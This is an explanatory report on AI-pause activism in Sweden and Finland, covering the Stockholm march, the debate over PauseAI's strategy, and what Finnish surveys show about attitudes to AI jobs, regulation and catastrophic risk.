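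The stated reason for the Stockholm march was catastrophic risk, and the slogan was "Control AI – before it's too late!" According to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written news summary, the Swedish chapter warned in its invitation that a continued race could lead people to lose control over systems with superhuman abilities, with irreversible consequences. The organisers also asked visitors to their website to email members of parliament. The day before the march, Göran Hådén of the Swedish chapter called for cooperation between the political blocs in a Syre opinion piece, *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten* (2026).

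*Paula, 19, ordnar demonstration mot AI* (2026), published in the working-life magazine Arbetsvärlden, profiles Paula Lagos, one of the organisers of the Stockholm demonstration. Lagos wanted to slow down the most advanced AI and also to warn people about what AI would do to their jobs.

The Stockholm crowd was smaller than the one in Helsinki in November, though Sweden has nearly twice as many people as Finland. Logging seems to draw more Nordic protesters than the possible end of human control, perhaps because the latter is hard to photograph. But 800 people is a large crowd by the movement's own standards. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched through London for a pause, in what a PauseAI (2026) press release called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Stockholm is a far smaller city, and its protest may have drawn more than twice as many people.

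Sweden and Finland are similar, so the contrast probably arose because somebody in Sweden founded a chapter and kept it going. The chapter had a named lead by early 2026, and by December it had a website, an argument in the newspapers and a 19-year-old willing to give interviews. Finland has few people likely to do this work, and several of them have jobs with organisations abroad. EA Finland, which might have helped a new group, lost most of its staff in 2024.

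### The argument over protest

PauseAI's leaders have tried to convince the rest of the AI safety community that groups like theirs deserve its money and time. In the LessWrong post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that building a social movement is valuable and badly neglected, because it may make attempts to govern AI significantly more likely to succeed. Maxime Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

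Protest might help policy work in Finland. Busy candidates in the 2027 election might read Tutke's 15 recommendations sooner if voters at the market square keep asking about AI. Protest can also reach people who would never join a reading group. A Finnish group could copy Bister's method, since Parliament must consider any citizens' initiative that 50,000 people sign within six months.

Protest about AI risk is probably neglected, but it is much harder to show that extra effort would help. The data-centre movement is weak evidence that it would. That movement grew very quickly, but its supporters were angry about a felled forest and a foreign company, and according to The Break—Down, Google had to stop work before the protests became widespread. A movement about loss of control may have to wait for the kind of accident it hopes to prevent.

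Some people who take the risk seriously think a pause could backfire. If only the more careful developers stopped, the careless ones would catch up. PauseAI's insistence on binding international rules is a good answer to this, provided that governments can enforce them. If everyone stopped but chips kept improving, developers might leap ahead as soon as the pause ended. That risk depends on whether the rules also cover chips. Another objection is that safety researchers would have no newer models to study during a pause. This seems the weakest of the three, because researchers are a long way from understanding the models that already exist.

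A PauseAI group in Finland would have to choose between joining a broader protest and marching alone. At the London march in February, Fournes told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything," and listed safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity among their concerns. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, a report on the march, treats this mix of motives as both a challenge and an opportunity. In Finland, the group could join more than a thousand people who already march past Google's office. But it would have to stand beside speakers who think AI is mostly hype, and its own demand might come last on the list or be dropped. If it marched alone, its demand would be clear, but it might have only a few dozen people. The Stockholm organisers avoided this choice by drawing a crowd under their own slogan, but a first Finnish protest, with no chapter behind it, probably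 could not do the same.

Da Rui and Fournes's post set aside PauseAI US, describing it as a separate organisation with different leaders and a different approach. One reader objected that nobody could judge PauseAI without looking at how the two organisations had developed together, and that an organisation asking for money should have been more open about this. The two may well be legally separate, but newspaper readers and politicians will see the same name. Anyone who founds PauseAI Finland will also be associated with whatever Finns have read about the groups already using that name.

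## What surveys show about Finnish opinion on AI risk

Anyone who hopes to found a protest group in Finland, or to collect 50,000 signatures for a citizens' initiative, needs to know what Finns already think about AI. Plenty of survey figures are available, but they measure different opinions: worry about everyday harms such as fraud, lost jobs or lost privacy; support for stricter regulation; and belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. People can hold one of these opinions without the others. Someone who wants labels on AI-made pictures may never have thought about human extinction, and some of those who expect a catastrophe may doubt that any law can prevent it.

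### The Sitra and Reaktor discussion

In September 2025, Sitra, a Finnish public fund that studies the country's future, and the technology consultancy Reaktor held an online discussion called "What do you think about AI, Finland?" It was about AI in public services such as health care, benefits and taxation. According to Sitra's *Summary*, 6,429 people took part between 5 and 28 September and cast 352,929 votes.

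Participants voted on short statements, choosing to agree, disagree or skip. For about the first two weeks, they could also propose their own statements. The organisers started with 20 statements on the subject and five about the participants themselves, such as whether they had a degree. Citizens proposed more than 560, and the moderators put 169 of them to the vote. The platform, Voxit, then grouped people who had voted similarly, leaving out anyone who had responded to fewer than seven statements.

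This produced an "AI-cautious" group of 3,799 people and an "AI-positive" group of 868. The two groups agreed on many points. Of those who voted on each statement, 96% wanted the right to know what data AI had collected about them, 93% wanted clear labels on AI-generated data and images, and 92% disagreed that politicians knew enough about AI.

The groups disagreed about what they would let AI do for them personally. In the positive group, 63% wanted an AI doctor on their phone, compared with 9% of the cautious group. Most of the positive group (78%) were happy for AI to summarise their health and medication to speed up a doctor's appointment, but most of the cautious group (73%) were not.

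The size of the two camps depends heavily on the method. By Voxit's method, fewer than one in five of the grouped participants were positive about AI. A data analyst who sorted the same votes differently found 38% optimists, 38% sceptics and 24% "critical adopters", who use AI but want it strictly governed.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to other Finns. *Demokraattinen tekoäly Suomessa* (Härkönen, Hantula and Aalto, 2026) reports that the organisers sent invitations by post to 10,000 randomly chosen people, but also advertised on a tabloid's website and on social media. Anyone in Finland could join without logging in. The organisers wanted as many people as possible rather than a perfect cross-section. Most participants lived in cities, and a fairly high share had a higher education.

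A large number of participants reduces random error but doesn't solve this problem. If people who care about data protection are more likely to click on the advert, 6,000 volunteers will exaggerate national concern as much as 600 would. Many participants also left early. More than a thousand cast just one vote, and only 2,142 voted on the right to know about one's data, so the 96% of them who agreed make up about a third of all participants.

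Härkönen and colleagues write in their memo that the results of the discussion do not describe a uniform national opinion. On the day the memo was published, 5 March 2026, the other organiser, Reaktor, put out a press release titled *Finns want AI in public services to be transparent, European, and human-led* (2026). It includes a sample instruction telling a language model to follow principles that reflect "the views of the majority of Finns". The discussion can't show what the majority of Finns think, so the memo describes the results more accurately.

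The discussion is even weaker evidence of opinion on catastrophic risk. None of the organisers' 20 statements mentioned a catastrophe, loss of control or a pause in development. The moderators rejected almost 400 proposals, mostly because they repeated an existing statement or were too general to become a rule for public services. One rejected proposal read, in full, "I don't want AI, I'm 82 years old." The moderators would probably have rejected a proposal about human extinction too.

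Several statements from citizens called for more discussion of AI's opportunities instead of "getting stuck in horror scenarios". These were the nearest thing to a vote on the subject. Each drew more than 2,000 responses, and clearly more than half agreed. Tutke might find this discouraging, but the wording invites agreement, and in a discussion of public services "horror scenarios" might just as well mean mass surveillance or wrongly refused benefits.

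### Worry about work and everyday life

*Työelämägallup 2026* (Hyry, 2026) reports a survey with a proper sample that covers worry about AI and jobs. The polling company Verian carried it out for Yrittäjät, the federation of Finnish entrepreneurs, from 8 to 18 May 2026. Verian used an internet panel to question 1,098 people in the workforce, including some who were laid off or unemployed. Asked "Do you experience AI as a threat in your work?", 16% answered yes and 77% no.

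A year earlier, 14% had answered yes, so the change is small enough to be chance. Over the same period, the share who used AI every day rose from 15% to 27%, so much heavier use has not so far made Finnish workers much more afraid of it. The worry is more common among lower-level office staff (25%) and the unemployed (31%), though the figure for the unemployed comes from only 74 people.

The same survey is a good example of how much the wording matters. Verian put three questions to the same people, in the same days, that a journalist might use to report how many Finns worry about AI and their jobs:

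| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| AI has increased uncertainty (one option in a list of effects on their work or field) | 9% |
| They experience AI as a threat in their work | 16% |
| AI can replace some of their current tasks | 34% |

These shares correspond to roughly 100, 175 and 375 people. The lowest figure comes from a list on which people could tick several effects, and they may have ticked only the ones that came to mind most readily. The direct question makes everybody consider whether AI is a threat. The highest figure concerns what AI can do, and people may welcome being replaced at tasks they dislike, such as filling in expense claims. Accurate quotes from this survey could therefore leave readers with opposite impressions, depending on which figure is used.

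Tampere University's *AI transforms work in Finland* reports that many employees see AI as a potential threat to their professional identity. People can have this worry even when they are fairly sure of keeping their jobs.

Consumers have a more practical worry about whether AI gets things right. In a survey for Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, 58% of respondents used AI in their daily lives, particularly in their leisure time and to look for information (*Artificial intelligence is becoming more common in everyday life*, 2026). They found it easy to use but treated its answers with caution and checked them against other sources.

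The Finnish Science Barometer, which the association Tieteen tiedotus publishes every two years, includes the broadest question on AI. Between 17 and 24 May 2024, Verian surveyed 1,006 adults from its panel for *Tiedebarometri 2024* (2024) about their attitude to AI and its use in society. Of these, 51% were positive and 39% negative. Men were more positive than women (56% against 45%), and people in leading positions were the most positive, at 74%.

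That average covers very different opinions about particular uses. Of the same people, 78% approved of facial recognition for fighting crime, 44% of AI in teaching, 25% of AI help in choosing employees and 13% of automatic weapons. "Are you for or against AI?" is therefore a poor question, because the answer depends on which use people have in mind. The figures are old for a fast-moving subject. AI was the special theme of the 2024 edition, so later editions may not repeat the questions.

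The Greens' programme of October 2026 called runaway AI an existential threat. Both Verian surveys give results by party, and neither suggests that unusual fear of AI among Green voters explains why. In 2024, 52% of Green supporters were positive about AI, almost exactly the national figure. In May 2026, 17% experienced it as a threat at work, also close to the average, though only 64 Green supporters answered.

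### Support for regulation

Participants in the Sitra discussion strongly favoured rules on AI. In the cautious group 95%, and in the positive group 69%, agreed that public services should not introduce AI tools without thoroughly assessing their benefits and risks. Large majorities of both groups wanted a human to answer for an AI system's mistakes.

Support was lower for a rule that sounded more like a ban. Half of the positive group and 66% of the cautious group wanted the public sector to make environmental impact a criterion when buying AI. But fewer than half of all voters agreed that public services should restrict their use of AI because of its environmental impact. Voters gave these answers a year before the march against data centres, and some may have changed their minds since.

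Härkönen and colleagues point out that Finnish and EU law already covers most of the concerns people raised. A person who demands that officials respect data protection is asking them to follow existing law, which is not evidence that the person supports new limits on frontier AI.

Finland also took part in the largest international study of the subject, which the University of Melbourne ran with the consultancy KPMG. Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Finland among 17 countries surveyed in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. For the latest round, researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

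*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the countries surveyed, 70% of respondents thought regulation necessary, 43% thought existing laws adequate, and 76% supported international law. The last figure is encouraging for PauseAI, whose demand depends on a treaty. But most respondents also accepted AI. In the advanced economies, 65% accepted the use of AI systems, though only 39% trusted them. These are averages over many countries, and Finns may differ from them considerably.

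Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, provides only limited evidence about attitudes to AI. The European Commission cites a 2026 edition in which 83% of Finns wanted digital policy to be a high priority, but digital policy also includes broadband and electronic identity cards, so many of them may not have been concerned about AI. Across the EU, according to data.europa.eu, 62% thought digital technologies, including AI, had a positive effect on the economy, and 50% thought so about jobs. Comparing that 50% with Verian's 16% doesn't show that Finns are calmer than other Europeans, because Eurobarometer asked about the effect of digital technology on people's jobs, while Verian asked whether respondents felt threatened in their own.

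Comparing Finland with Sweden is similarly difficult. The series in the SOM Institute's *Svensk AI-opinion 2023* (2026) tracks how many Swedes use chatbots privately, at work and at school. *Svenska folket och AI 2025* (2025), from SKR, the association of Swedish municipalities and regions, tracks general attitudes. Neither repeats Verian's question about threats at work. The Melbourne study is a better basis for comparison because it asked the same questions in every country and reports results for each. The march of 800 people in Stockholm is not evidence that Swedes in general fear AI more than Finns do, because a good organiser can draw a crowd even where most people are unconcerned.

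### Extinction, loss of control and a pause

Neither the Science Barometer nor Verian's workplace survey included questions about human extinction, loss of control over AI or a pause in AI development. A Finnish poll on one of these topics may exist, perhaps commissioned by a newspaper or broadcaster, but none is easy to find. For now, it isn't possible to say reliably what share of Finns believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, or whether a pause would be popular.

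Existing survey answers about uses of AI don't show whether Finns think it threatens humanity. Automatic weapons were the least popular use of AI in the Science Barometer, with 75% negative about them and 48% very negative. The Greens named such weapons alongside AI that has escaped human control. But people can object to a weapon on moral grounds without expecting it to threaten humanity.

General distrust of AI is an even worse measure of concern about AI risk. In the Sitra discussion, 89% of those who voted on the question were not prepared to rely on AI's decisions for their life and health. The cautious group thought AI too immature for this. Of that group, 92% disagreed that it was advanced enough to make the right decisions for a person's wellbeing, and the group also doubted that it would do much for productivity. PauseAI worries that AI will soon be too capable, so this distrust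 may not translate into support for its campaign. Many Finnish sceptics seem closer to the data-centre campaigner Sakari Bister, who thinks the technology is hardly worth the electricity, and they may see warnings about superhuman machines as more industry hype.

The wish to keep people in charge is more promising for campaigners. In both of Sitra's groups, around nine in ten wanted a human to review decisions made with AI and take responsibility for them. A campaigner could argue that loss of control is the extreme case of what these people already object to. But wanting an official to check a benefit decision is a much smaller demand than wanting every developer in the world to stop training larger models.

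Finns' general view of threats may not help such a campaign either. The business-funded think tank EVA (2025) asked Finns about threats to the country, to themselves and to those close to them. More people than in autumn 2023 stressed the danger of a military attack, though they were still a minority, and ratings of other threats had fallen. Respondents thought Finland was reasonably well prepared, especially for dangers from abroad. People this calm may be slow to worry about a new catastrophe, particularly one that the government cannot prepare for alone.

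One good poll would answer many of the open questions. It could ask how likely people think it is that AI will cause a catastrophe in their lifetime, and ask the same about pandemics and nuclear war, since a figure for AI alone is hard to interpret. It could ask half the sample whether they support an international pause, and the other half whether they would support one even if it delayed new medicines or cost Finland investment. These questions should come before any others about AI, because Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that reading headlines about catastrophe makes people more worried about it, and a questionnaire that lists alarming possibilities could easily do the same. A representative sample of about a thousand people, the size Verian already uses, would give the overall shares to within about three percentage points.
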